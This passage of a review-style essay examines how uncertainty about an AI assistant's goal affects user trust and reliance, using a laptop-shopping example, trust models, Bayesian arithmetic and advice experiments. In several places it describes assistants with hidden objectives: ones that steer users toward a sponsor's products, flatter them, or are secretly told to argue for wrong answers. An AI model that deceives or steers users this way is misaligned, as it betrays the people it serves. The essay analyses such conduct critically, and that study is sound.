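# Goal ambiguity in AI assistants and its effect on user trust and reliance

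## What it means for an assistant's goal to be unclear

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks requested in ordinary language. People consult assistants about purchases, illnesses, essays and legal letters, often without knowing what the company behind them set out to achieve. Goal ambiguity is a user's uncertainty about what an AI system is meant to achieve, for whom, and within what limits. Research on it grew out of older work on trust in machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, where the designer and the operator usually wanted the same thing.

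Suppose a student asks an assistant which laptop to buy, and it recommends model A. An assistant built to find the best fit for her could have given that answer. So could one rewarded in training for pleasing users, since she had said she liked the brand, or one that a retailer set up to sell a sponsor's stock. The invented scores below, out of ten, show how this can happen.

| Laptop | Fit with the student's needs | Chance of pleasing her | Sponsor's profit |
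|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Whichever column the system maximises, it recommends A. If A sells out, the best-fit assistant recommends B, while the pleasing and selling assistants both recommend C. A second recommendation can therefore help a student identify the best-fit assistant, but it can't help her tell the other two apart. It also helps only if she already knows that B suits her better than C, which is more or less what she was asking.

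### Target, beneficiary and limits

The student may not know what target the system pursues, whose interests it serves, or where its task ends. She may also know one of these without knowing the others. If the shop tells her that its assistant ranks laptops by customer ratings, she knows the target, but not whether the shop chose ratings because they help buyers or because highly rated models have larger profit margins. If a consumers' association ran the assistant purely for its members' benefit, she would still have to find out whether it ranks laptops by lowest price or longest working life.

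The limits of the task are easier to overlook. It may be unclear whether the assistant should stop after naming a laptop or also recommend insurance, store the user's budget for later and place the order. If the user only wanted advice, placing the order is a failure even if the laptop is exactly right. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, observes that once a system can act, the user must judge whether it should have taken the action at all, as well as whether the output is correct.

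A stated goal is what the provider or the assistant says the assistant is for, such as "helping you find the right laptop". The operative objective is what the system's training, instructions or deployment actually lead it to pursue. If somebody keeps that objective from the user, it is a hidden objective, but the stated goal and the operative objective can also differ without any deceit. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, describe a medical assistant whose developers train it further on a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss illnesses. Its advice is likely to sound compelling but be unsafe, although nobody intended that.

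Goal ambiguity depends on what the user knows, so it does not simply track the gap between the stated goal and the operative objective. Even when the stated goal is true, it is ambiguous to the student if she has no means of telling. If it is false and she believes it without hesitation, she is mistaken, but the goal is not ambiguous to her. This is arguably the worse position, since a person who is unsure at least has a reason to check. A shop whose assistant openly recommends only the shop's own stock has a conflict of interest, meaning that it gains from advice that is worse for the user, but the student has little doubt about the assistant's goal.

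### Three neighbouring kinds of uncertainty

Goal ambiguity is different from uncertainty about accuracy. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The crew misjudged the system's accuracy, but nothing suggests that they were unsure of its purpose. The opposite can happen in the laptop case. Even if every figure the assistant gives for model A is true, and the student checks the weight, memory and price herself, she still does not know why A heads the list, because a seller could also pick true statements.

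Doubt about accuracy and doubt about goals are harder to separate for the recommendation itself. "A weighs 1.2 kilograms" is true or false regardless of anyone's purpose, but "A is the best choice" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what A is best for, and for whom. Some apparent doubt about accuracy is therefore doubt about goals.

There is some evidence that users' trust responds separately to an assistant's accuracy and to the goal it pursues. *What Needs Attention?* (2025), which examined software developers' trust in generative AI, found that the strongest effects on trust came from output quality and from "goal maintenance", the match between the developer's ongoing goals and what the tool does. One participant complained that "Sometimes AI takes us in different directions." This complaint is about drift, and the finding has little bearing on how trust depends on whom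 the tool works for.

A vague request is different from an unclear goal. Suppose the student knows that a consumers' association built the assistant to find its members the best fit, and she asks only "which laptop should I buy?", without mentioning her budget or that she cycles to lectures. Her request is vague even though the assistant's goal is clear, and a clarifying question would fix the request. Now suppose she asks an assistant she knows nothing about for a laptop under 1.5 kilograms with 16 gigabytes of memory for less than 900 euros. Her request is specific, but four models qualify, and she cannot tell why the assistant puts one of them first when it has to rank them.

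In practice, users find it hard to tell the two apart. Manzini and colleagues note that an assistant may depart from the user's goals merely because the user gave poor instructions or the system misinterpreted them. If a heavy gaming machine tops the list, the student may have forgotten to mention the bicycle, or somebody may have paid for the position. A vague request also widens the range of answers that a seller could defend as reasonable, which makes it easier for a hidden objective to influence the answer.

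Finally, an unclear goal differs from opacity about how the system computed an answer. Imagine that the shop publishes its formula, which gives 40 per cent of the score to value for money, 30 per cent to battery life and 30 per cent to the number of units in stock. The student can recompute every ranking by hand, but she cannot tell from the formula whether stock counts because it spares her a six-week wait or because the shop wants to clear its warehouse. For the reverse case, imagine that an independent testing body trains a neural network to predict how satisfied buyers are with their laptops after three years, and checks it against new buyers every month. Nobody can follow the network's calculations, but its goal is about as clear as a goal can be.

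*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas interacting with the model as a black box is both. The second claim may go too far, since the laptop table shows that a few interactions can reveal little when different objectives favour the same answer. The first claim fits both cases above, because the open formula leaves the student guessing and the closed network does not necessarily do so.

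Explanations often reduce uncertainty about both an assistant's method and its aim, which is one reason people confuse the two. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which a path planner proposed a new route for a drone. When participants saw why the planner wanted the change, compliance doubled, and trust and compliance were no longer correlated. Such a reason may clarify both the method and the aim, so the result alone does not show which made the difference.

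### Trust, reliance and noticing errors

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve his or her goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The goals in this definition are the user's. Reliance is the user's behaviour towards the system's output, such as accepting, checking or rejecting it. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to action. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability can intervene along the way. The student may trust the assistant but buy nothing because she has no money, or distrust it but buy model A anyway because term starts on Monday.

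Measuring trust is therefore not the same as measuring good judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and gives the usual definitions. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. The crew of the Royal Majesty overrelied. Lee and See describe the opposite failure in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Raees and Papangelis add that a person who accepts every recommendation from a highly accurate system will do well on the task without having distinguished good advice from bad.

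These definitions assume that advice is correct or incorrect regardless of anyone's purpose. That works fairly well for tasks with an answer key, but choosing a laptop is not such a task. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) points out that the word "failure" implies falling short of an expected standard, which raises the question of who sets the standard and who decides whether the system has met it. Recommending a 2.6-kilogram gaming laptop to a student who travels by bicycle is bad for the student but good for a sponsor with many of them to sell. When the topic is goal ambiguity, the standard has to be the user's. Appropriate reliance then means accepting output that is right for the user's purpose and rejecting output that is not, and the definitions of overreliance and underreliance change in the same way.

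Error detection means noticing that an output is wrong or does not serve the user's purpose. This includes noticing that an assistant is steering the user towards somebody else's goal, which is probably harder than noticing other errors. The student can catch a false battery figure by looking up the specification, but to catch steering she needs some idea of what an assistant working for her would have recommended. If she had a firm idea of that, she would have had less need to ask.

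### Where goals enter the two standard models of trust

Two older models of trust still shape much of this research. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, describes both as very influential and adopted by other fields. Lee and See's model describes what trust in automation is based on. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), from management research, aims to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another.

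Lee and See distinguish performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why somebody developed it. For the student, performance is the assistant's record of getting specifications and prices right, process is how it ranks products, and purpose is why the shop put it on the website.

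Purpose is the basis of trust that concerns goals, but Lee and See combine several ideas in it. They define it as the degree to which people use the automation within the designers' intent, but also say that it describes why the automation exists and that it corresponds to benevolence, a positive orientation towards the person doing the trusting. These ideas line up fairly well with the limits of the task, its target and its beneficiary, and like those they can vary independently. A student who takes a sales assistant's advice is using it as its designers intended, and she may know why it exists, yet goodwill towards her may be absent. Lee and See expect that operators who know the designer's intent will tend to trust the automation to achieve the goals it was designed to achieve. That is useful in a power station, where the operator shares those goals, but in a shop it could mean that the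 student trusts the assistant to sell her something.

In Lee and See's account, people may also infer one basis of trust from another, going from the performance they observe to the process, and from the process to the purpose. A student who finds the assistant right about three specifications may conclude that it is well made and that it is there to help her. The second conclusion is understandable, but it does not follow, for the reason the table gives. Lee and See suggest that designs that make such inferences easier would promote more appropriate trust, but this holds only where good performance is a sign of good purpose.

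Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This makes trust an intention to take a risk, whereas Lee and See treat it as an attitude that comes before that intention. Mayer and colleagues also stress that predictability is not enough for trust. Their example is a boss who always "shoots the messenger", whose employees don't bring bad news because they can predict the reaction. Similarly, an assistant known to always recommend the sponsor's laptop is predictable, but that alone gives users no reason to trust it.

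In their model, willingness to trust depends on three perceived qualities. Ability is the skill to have influence in a specific domain. Benevolence is how much the trusted party seems to want to do good to the truster, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and its signs include a match between words and deeds. To show that these qualities can vary separately, the paper describes an employee choosing a mentor. A manager may be able and honest but have no particular attachment to the employee. If the employee confides a mistake, such a manager may use the information in whatever way helps the company most. The student is in a similar position when she tells the assistant the most she could spend. The product specifications it gives may be right and its statements true, but the retailer may still use the figure to move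 her towards the top of her range.

Benevolence directly concerns goals, because it is about whose interests the system serves. Ability mostly does not, although its restriction to a domain bears on where the task ends. Integrity is harder to place. Lee and See's table of earlier studies pairs ability with performance, integrity with process and benevolence with purpose, which leaves integrity outside the realm of goals. Manzini and colleagues instead distinguish competence from alignment, the fit between a system or its developer and the user's values and interests, and they put both integrity and benevolence under alignment. Their grouping seems better for goal ambiguity. A ranking formula may suit the shop's situation very well, as Lee and See's process requires, and still follow a principle that the student would reject if asked. Integrity also involves a match between words and deeds,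 and when the words are a stated goal and the deeds reveal the operative objective, that match is as much a question about goals as benevolence is.

Mayer and colleagues add a factor that belongs to the truster, a general propensity to trust, which sets how much a person trusts another party before knowing anything about them. Lee and See report from the literature on relationships that such differences between people matter most when a situation is ambiguous. Two students who get the same unexplained recommendation may therefore react quite differently, and an observer may not learn much about the assistant from either reaction.

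### Whether the purpose belongs to the machine or to its designer

Benevolence and integrity are qualities of people, and Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to a party whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". This raises the question of whether a laptop assistant can have a purpose at all. Manzini and colleagues discuss the view, held by some philosophers, that it is a category error to talk of trusting a machine. On this view, trust involves expectations about motives and commitments, which machines lack, so people can rely on machines, in the sense of predicting them, but cannot properly trust them.

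One reply is that the purpose belongs to people. Lee and See accept that automation lacks intentionality but say it embodies the intentions of its designers. Manzini and colleagues describe a similar position, on which trust in an AI system is derivative: the user trusts those who designed, developed or tested it. Another reply is that people attribute motives to machines that speak, and their beliefs about what they are dealing with can change how they treat it. In a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan that Lee and See recount, participants running a pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, or to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Their trust predicted delegation to the automation more strongly than delegation to the supposed person.

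The category-error argument may well be right about motives, but the student still wants to know what selects the laptop at the top of her list, and that question has an answer even if nothing in the machine has a motive. The designer-based reply fits a thermostat, whose maker specified what it does. It fits less well with a system that learns from data, because, as Manzini and colleagues point out, such systems can act in ways their developers did not intend. A company may sincerely intend its assistant to give helpful advice and end up with one that flatters users. It therefore seems best to distinguish the designer's intention from the operative objective, which is what the system's behaviour tends to bring about. Describing that objective requires no view about machine minds. Uncertainty about either the intention or the objective can leave the student unsure what she is dealing with.

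An assistant's goal can also be unclear because more than one company may shape what it does. Manzini and colleagues note that one company may develop a model that another turns into a product. The laptop recommendation could serve several separate purposes, none of which is the assistant's only one: those of a laboratory that trained the model to give answers people rate highly, a retailer that told it to feature items in stock, and a manufacturer that paid for prominence.

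The goal of a general-purpose assistant is harder to judge than that of a single-purpose machine. Lyons and colleagues contrast an autopilot with an autonomous drone that replaces a fighter pilot's wingman. The pilot's life depends on both, but the pilot readily accepts the autopilot because it performs a rigid function that is easy to verify. The pilot would recoil from the drone, having to ask whether it will help when help is needed. This is an illustration rather than an experimental result, but the reasoning is sound. People have little need to think about a machine's goals when they can predict what it will do, but they have to attribute some goal to an unpredictable machine to cooperate with it at all.

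Like the autopilot, a laptop-comparison website has a narrow function, which gives the student a fair idea of its goal and its limits, though not of who pays for it. A general assistant has no narrow function from which she could infer these things. On Monday it corrects her essay, on Tuesday it explains a rash, and on Wednesday it recommends a laptop, perhaps in a product that also carries advertising. Its goal in correcting the essay may not be its goal in recommending the laptop. *Assistant or Actor?* cites earlier work which found that people form expectations about multi-purpose AI systems from their first experiences and revise them only conservatively from one task to the next. If so, the student may trust the laptop recommendation because the assistant helped with her essay. She would instead need what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that varies with the particular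 function of the system.

Several researchers doubt that the older models apply this broadly. Chiou argues that Lee and See's account suits a human supervising automation in a well-defined task, but that in more open settings researchers will learn more by studying value alignment and how people's decisions depend on one another. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) likewise argues that research on trust in automation captures only part of how people respond to conversational AI. The concepts of purpose and benevolence hold up fairly well against these criticisms, but the assumption that a supervisor needs to learn the purpose only once looks dated.

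Even if users learn an assistant's purpose, they may find that it is meant to benefit someone else. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, propose criteria for machines that work alongside people. One criterion requires the machine to put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of its user's goals when the two conflict. In a civilian setting, if the student's university supplies the assistant and has a contract with the maker of model B, an assistant that recommends B is doing its job. The student cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether it reflects her needs, the university's contract or a payment from the manufacturer.

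## Does appropriate trust require knowing the goal?

A student who cannot tell why an assistant recommended a laptop may still follow the recommendation and get a good laptop. The claim that goal ambiguity undermines appropriate reliance therefore needs an argument. A natural one is as follows.

1. Trusting an assistant means trusting it to do something in particular.
2. An output is an error only if it falls short of some goal.
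3. A user who does not know the assistant's goal cannot tell which of its outputs fall short.
4. Therefore, goal ambiguity undermines appropriate reliance.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Someone who cannot tell which outputs serve her purpose can rely on them appropriately only by luck. Premises 1 and 2 mainly serve to make premise 3 plausible.

### Trust as belief in a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) defend a strict form of premise 1. They hold that all trust in AI is contractual. A person trusts a system when she believes it will keep a specific contract and accepts that she will suffer if it doesn't. A contract is any behaviour that someone finds useful to count on, such as classifying images correctly, treating races equally or keeping data private. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it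 can keep that contract, and trust is warranted only if this capability causes it. The test is whether the trust would change if the capability changed. A student who trusts a laptop assistant because its page looks expensive fails this test, since she would trust a worse model behind the same page just as much.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting someone in general, without a particular task in mind, rests on many contracts. This seems right for an assistant that both corrects essays and recommends laptops. Their demand that the contract be explicit is harder to accept. They allow for implicit contracts in the abstract, but write in the body that to discuss trust between people and AI "the contract must be explicit". The two statements are consistent if the demand applies to whoever studies or evaluates trust. The student can trust an assistant to find her a decent laptop without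 working out what she means by "decent", but nobody can judge whether her trust was warranted without specifying what she was counting on. She may have expected the assistant to find what suits her, while the retailer intended it to help customers choose among the products it wants to sell. The assistant can then keep the retailer's contract while breaking hers.

Premise 2 does not cover plain facts such as a battery figure, but it holds for recommendations and seems to hold for other outputs too. Jacovi and colleagues mention a model that sorts medical samples into classes. It may be useless for sorting and still reveal strong correlations that give researchers leads on what causes a disease, so the same outputs fail one contract and satisfy another. They also point out that fairness has several formal definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once, so whether a credit score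 is unfair depends partly on which definition somebody chose.

### Whose goal defines a failure

Premise 3 is the weakest because "goal" no longer refers to the same party's goal as in premise 2. An output fails when it doesn't meet the user's goal, but the goal the user doesn't know is the assistant's. The student has a fair idea of what she wants. If she asks for something light and the assistant offers a 2.6-kilogram gaming machine, she can reject it without knowing the assistant's purpose. A programmer can run a piece of code against his tests, and someone who asked for a shorter letter can read the letter. Goal ambiguity does these people little harm, and premise 3 is false as a general statement.

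A weaker premise survives, which is that knowing the assistant's goal gives users evidence about whether an output fails them when they cannot judge it directly. This covers many requests, since people often ask assistants because they cannot judge the answer themselves. Experience afterwards does not always help either. Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, describe an older economic model, by De Jaegher and Jegers, of a doctor who recommends a cheap or an expensive treatment. The expensive one cures both the mild and the severe form of an illness, so a patient who takes it and recovers cannot tell whether the cheap one would have worked. Similarly, a student who pays 1,400 euros for a laptop that does everything she needs cannot tell from using it whether an 800-euro model would have been enough. If it would have been, she overpaid even though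 the purchase met her goal. Experiments also suggest that users often miss steering while it is happening.

Knowing an assistant's goal can give users evidence about when to trust it. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is no more accurate than a coin toss overall but is consistently better on some kinds of case than on others. Once users learn this pattern, they can trust the classifier on the cases it handles well, although its overall accuracy has not changed. Learning that a shop's assistant favours the shop's own brand helps the student in the same way, because she then knows which parts of its advice to doubt, even though the advice has not improved.

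The errors that interest her have two sources, which match Manzini and colleagues' distinction between competence and alignment. They argue that an assistant deserves trust if it is both competent and aligned. To deserve trust, its developer needs the skill to build a capable assistant and the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one. Their example of misplaced trust in alignment is a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes. The assistant may be extremely good at booking holidays, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. They add that developers know far more than users about what the technology optimises for, so users struggle to tell when their trust in a developer is justified.

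### What a perfect reasoner would believe

A numerical example can illustrate the weaker premise. Suppose the student is choosing between laptops A and B and, before asking the assistant, thinks each is equally likely to be the better one for her. She knows that 80 per cent of shopping assistants are loyal and that a loyal assistant identifies the better laptop 90 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent are selling assistants, which always recommend A. She doesn't know which kind she is using, and it recommends A.

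If A is better, she hears "choose A" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92. If B is better, she hears it with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. A and B were equally likely to be better before she heard the advice, so Bayes' rule now gives A a probability of 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.28), or about 0.77. Here is the same calculation for 1,000 students, half of whom would be better off with A.

| Assistant | Students told "choose A" | Of these, A is better for | Students told "choose B" | Of these, B is better for |
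|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal (800 students) | 400 | 360 | 400 | 360 |
| Selling (200 students) | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 600 | 460 | 400 | 360 |

The figure of 0.77 is correct for the 600 students as a group but not for any individual student. Those with a loyal assistant should be 90 per cent confident in A, and those with a selling assistant should be 50 per cent confident, as they were before they asked. Even a perfect reasoner who can't tell which assistant they have will therefore trust the loyal one too little and the selling one too much. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that is reasonable given the evidence from trust in something that deserves it. The student's confidence is reasonable given the evidence, but it can't match what their assistant deserves, because the recommendation "choose A" looks the same from either source.

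Whether this affects what she does depends on her alternatives. If she has to buy A or B today, goal ambiguity does her no harm, because she should buy A even if the assistant is selling, when A is as good a bet as B. Suppose instead that she can keep her old laptop, and that the better new one (net of its price) is worth 100 points to her and the worse one nothing. If the old laptop is worth 60, she follows the advice, since A is worth 77 on average when she doesn't know the assistant's goal. This is overreliance if the assistant is selling, because A is then worth only 50 on average. If the old laptop is worth 80, she ignores the advice, which is underreliance if the assistant is loyal, because A is then worth 90. If the old laptop is worth less than 50 or more than 90, she should do the same whichever assistant she has. Not knowing the goal does the most harm when the old laptop is worth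 about 77, but she still loses only about 9 points on average for each recommendation of A.

So the argument's conclusion holds for a middle band of decisions, and in a single yes-or-no decision the student is exposed to only one of the two errors. When reliance comes in degrees, she is exposed to both. If her confidence determines how long she spends reading reviews, she will read for too long when the assistant is loyal and not long enough when it is selling.

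The two possible answers also differ in reliability. Only a loyal assistant says "choose B", so a student who hears it can be 90 per cent confident in it, whatever share of assistants are selling. If that share rose from 20 to 50 per cent, the student's confidence in "choose A" should drop from 77 to about 63 per cent.

### Advisers whose bias is unknown

The selling assistant in this calculation is crude, and the loyal one says what it finds regardless of how the student will take it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who chooses what to say with the receiver's reaction in mind. The sender knows something the receiver does not, and the receiver's decision affects them both. In equilibrium, when each side responds as well as it can to the other, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the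 truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

A simple case shows why the ranges appear. Suppose the right amount for the student to spend is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 1,500 euros, and the assistant knows the amount. The retailer would like her to spend 100 euros more than that, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between what she spends and its own ideal. If she believed exact figures, the assistant would add 100 euros to each of them. She would learn to subtract 100, the assistant would then gain by adding more, and exact figures would become uninformative. The most informative message she could still believe is "under 800" or "over 800", on which she would spend 650 or 1,150 euros. When the right amount is exactly 800, the retailer's ideal is 900, which is 250 euros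 from either amount, so the assistant has no reason to shift the boundary. If the retailer wanted her to spend only 50 euros extra, three ranges would be possible. If it wanted 250 or more, she could not believe anything the assistant said about the amount.

In this model the receiver knows the sender's preferences, so there is no goal ambiguity, yet the student still loses information. Knowing the goal lets her interpret "over 800" correctly but not recover the exact figure. Some of the harm that people might blame on unclear goals is therefore due to the conflict of interest, and would remain even if the goal were fully disclosed.

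Uncertainty about the sender's preferences further limits credible communication. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, modelled investors who do not know whether a financial analyst shares their interests. Any such uncertainty, however small, prevents analysts from revealing everything they know. The model also produces coarse rating systems like those brokerages use, without assuming them. An analyst whose interests match the investors' can credibly deliver bad news under certain conditions, but never good news. Similarly, the student found "choose B" more believable than "choose A". Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, derived a similar pattern. Investors react more to bad news than to good, and the gap widens as they grow more suspicious. A large database of earnings forecasts supported this result.

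A loyal adviser under suspicion also has a reason to stop giving honest advice. Chung and Harbaugh tested this with 80 business students at Indiana University, half playing consultants and half playing clients. A consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was better for the client and recommended one. The client could accept the recommendation or take an outside option that paid the consultant nothing. When consultants earned the same from either project and clients knew this, consultants recommended B in only 10 per cent of the cases where A was better. In another treatment, each consultant had an even chance of earning more from A, and clients could not tell which consultants did. Consultants who did not earn more from A recommended B in 51 per cent of the cases where A was better, apparently because recommending A looked suspicious. Clients did not discount recommendations of B enough.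 They accepted 72 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent when they knew consultants were unbiased.

The experiment had only four sessions, and all participants met the treatments in the same order. Consultants without a stake in A also still wanted to make a sale, so they were not fully loyal. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that goal ambiguity only makes users misjudge advice, because here it changed the advice itself. Whether this applies to AI assistants depends on how developers build them. If a company adjusted its assistant according to how often customers accept its recommendations, the advice might become distorted in the same way without anyone intending it.

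Honest advice can fail when the receiver doubts the adviser's goal. *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) reports an experiment in which advisers wanted the same outcome as receivers, but receivers knew that their adviser might instead be a computer that always recommended the same large change. Most receivers accepted advice to make a moderate change and rejected advice to make the large one. Receivers who rejected the advice made no change, so when the large change was best, an adviser could do more good by recommending the moderate one. In the first round, 21 per cent of human advisers used this strategy, while 63 per cent planned to tell the truth in every case. After twenty rounds with feedback, the share using the strategy had risen to 45 per cent. An AI assistant may face the same choice with a suspicious user, who might ignore accurate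 advice but follow less accurate advice.

### Whether a track record is enough

Another objection is that users do need evidence about outputs they cannot judge, but that this evidence need not be about goals. *Trust in AI* gives the most developed version. It treats an AI system as a tool, a fixed function that turns inputs into outputs, and sets aside benevolence and integrity as concepts that do not apply to tools. On this view, a contract consists of a set of tasks, the range of cases they cover, and a rule for what counts as success. Trusting the system means estimating the probability that it will succeed, and anyone who can freely run it on the relevant cases can make that estimate without examining its internals.

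This works rather well for the student's problem. Suppose she could collect twenty occasions when her assistant said "choose A", and find out each time which laptop really was better. A loyal assistant would have about a 99 per cent chance of being right at least 15 times, and a selling assistant about a 2 per cent chance. She would know how far to rely on it without knowing who built it or why. The objection therefore shows that appropriate reliance does not strictly require knowing the goal.

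But the student buys a laptop about every five years and never finds out how the other one would have turned out. *Trust in AI* accounts for this by ranking kinds of access to a model. Developers who can run it at will rank above people who use a closed model through a web page that limits their use, and the sufficiency claim covers only the developers. The paper also separates trust in a tool from trust in a person or company that uses the tool on someone else, perhaps with conflicting incentives. It leaves a proper treatment of the second kind of trust out of scope, but that is the kind users of commercial assistants usually need. A consumers' association with enough access could run the twenty tests, or two thousand, and publish the results. This would help the student a great deal, although she would then have to trust the association.

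The student could also look for a pattern in the recommendations without learning any outcomes. Over a series of choices like the one above, a loyal assistant should favour the sponsor's product about half the time, while a selling assistant favours it every time. The probability that the assistant is loyal falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after two consecutive recommendations of the sponsor's products, and to about 0.11 after five. But she can count these recommendations only if she knows who the sponsor is, so she must already have a fairly specific suspicion about the goal.

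An adviser's record can also mislead when the adviser has a reason to build a good one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can demonstrate reliability only through actions. An adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, which is why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. The theory also identifies situations in which the adviser benefits from exploiting that reputation. A seller's assistant could give impeccable advice on cables and laptop bags and favour the sponsor only on laptops. A hundred good cable recommendations would then leave the student's confidence in its loyalty at 80 per cent, because a loyal assistant and one that favours the sponsor would both have made them. The tester can address this by including laptops among the test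 cases, but choosing test cases well requires some idea of what the assistant might be pursuing.

The argument for treating AI as a tool also assumes that the same input always gives the same output. This is true of a fixed program, but a provider can rewrite a hosted assistant's instructions overnight, and last year's record would then describe a different system. Users may predict the next version's behavior better by knowing who profits from the assistant than by running any number of tests on the previous one.

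### When knowing the goal misleads

Knowing an assistant's goal can make reliance worse if the user infers too much from it. Suppose the student learns, correctly, that her assistant is loyal. Her confidence in "choose A" should rise from 0.77 to 0.90, but only because loyal assistants in this example are 90 per cent accurate. If she needs the laptop for specialised engineering software, and the assistant is right about such machines only 60 per cent of the time, her new confidence is further from the correct figure than her old one. She has mistaken evidence of alignment for evidence of competence. Manzini and colleagues describe a related mistake. People who consult an assistant about their health may expect it to be committed to their well-being, as a doctor is professionally obliged to be, merely because it does a doctor's job.

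She may also be wrong about the goal. If every assistant, loyal or selling, displays the words "we work for you", she can't use them to tell which kind she has, and her confidence should stay at 0.77. If she believes the words, her confidence rises to 0.90, but for the 200 students in the table with a selling assistant, it should have been 0.50. A stated goal helps only to the extent that selling assistants are less likely than loyal ones to state it.

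These cases show that knowing the goal is not sufficient for appropriate reliance, but the argument never claimed that it was. A more direct challenge comes from the economics of advice. Li and Madarász (2008), cited both by Ballyk and by Chung and Harbaugh, model a sender who is always biased and a receiver who does not know in what way. In that model, disclosing the bias can harm communication, and keeping it secret often leaves both sides better off. In a setting closer to shopping advice, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) found that disclosure guarantees that some informative communication is possible, whereas communication may break down without it. The effect of revealing an adviser's goal thus depends on how the adviser responds. If an assistant's behaviour stays fixed, a student who reasons correctly can't do worse on average by learning its goal, since she could always ignore it.

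Guarantees can protect users even when an assistant's goal remains ambiguous. Manzini and colleagues draw on a philosophical distinction between trust and confidence, where confidence means relying on someone because of the rules and checks that govern them. A patient who knows nothing about the motives of a hospital's staff can still rely on them because of professional norms, certification and the law. On this view, people who cannot form beliefs about another party's motives should look for guarantees instead of trusting, especially when that party may legitimately have competing interests. For the student, a guarantee might be an enforced ban on paid placement or the right to return the laptop within a month. The ban would protect her even if she never thought about the assistant's goal, but the right of return would help only if she found out in time that the laptop was wrong for her.

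## How experiments measure trust, reliance and error detection

Experiments are needed to find out how people use an assistant whose goal is unclear, because calculations can only show what a perfect reasoner would do. To test whether goal ambiguity makes people rely on assistants badly, researchers have to vary what people know about the goal while keeping the advice the same. This is difficult because an assistant's goal normally affects its advice.

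### Changing what users know about the goal

In the laptop example, researchers could show several hundred students the same recommendation, telling half of them that a consumers' association built the assistant and the other half that a retailer did. If the groups then follow the recommendation at different rates, the difference must come from what they were told. But telling students who built the assistant gives both groups a definite belief about its goal, so this design measures the effect of believing in one goal rather than another, not the effect of being unsure. It may also change other beliefs, since some students will assume that a retailer knows more about laptops.

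Telling one group the assistant's goal and telling the other nothing comes closer to producing ambiguity. But the uninformed students may simply assume that the assistant works in their interest, and so have no doubt about its goal. And if the informed group reads that the assistant serves buyers, the favourable goal could itself make them rely on it more, apart from any effect of knowing the goal. Researchers can partly address these problems by asking the uninformed students what they think the goal is and how sure they are, and by adding a group that reads about an unfavourable goal.

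Researchers can instead tell users the same thing but change the system, for instance by secretly instructing the assistant to promote one brand. This shows how far an assistant can steer people and whether they notice. It cannot isolate the effect of goal ambiguity, because the advice changes along with the objective. Students who buy the wrong laptop might have been persuaded even if they had known that the assistant was told to promote it.

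Adding a disclosure to such an assistant addresses that last possibility, as long as the advice stays the same. But a notice such as "manufacturers pay for placement" both tells users about the goal and warns them to be careful. A comparison group that reads only a general reminder to check the advice would help separate the two effects.

Researchers can also vary how often the assistant's objective and the user's objective favour the same answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the adviser to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, the adviser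 always disagreed with the participant.

The adviser's instructions were a hidden objective, but the groups differed in how accurate the advice was. A well-meaning adviser who knew no physics could have given the same wrong answers. To separate goals from competence, researchers would need two assistants that are wrong equally often but in different patterns. For example, both could recommend the wrong laptop 30 times in 100, with the incompetent assistant's mistakes scattered across brands and the sponsored assistant's mistakes favouring the sponsor.

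### A trial that varies only ambiguity

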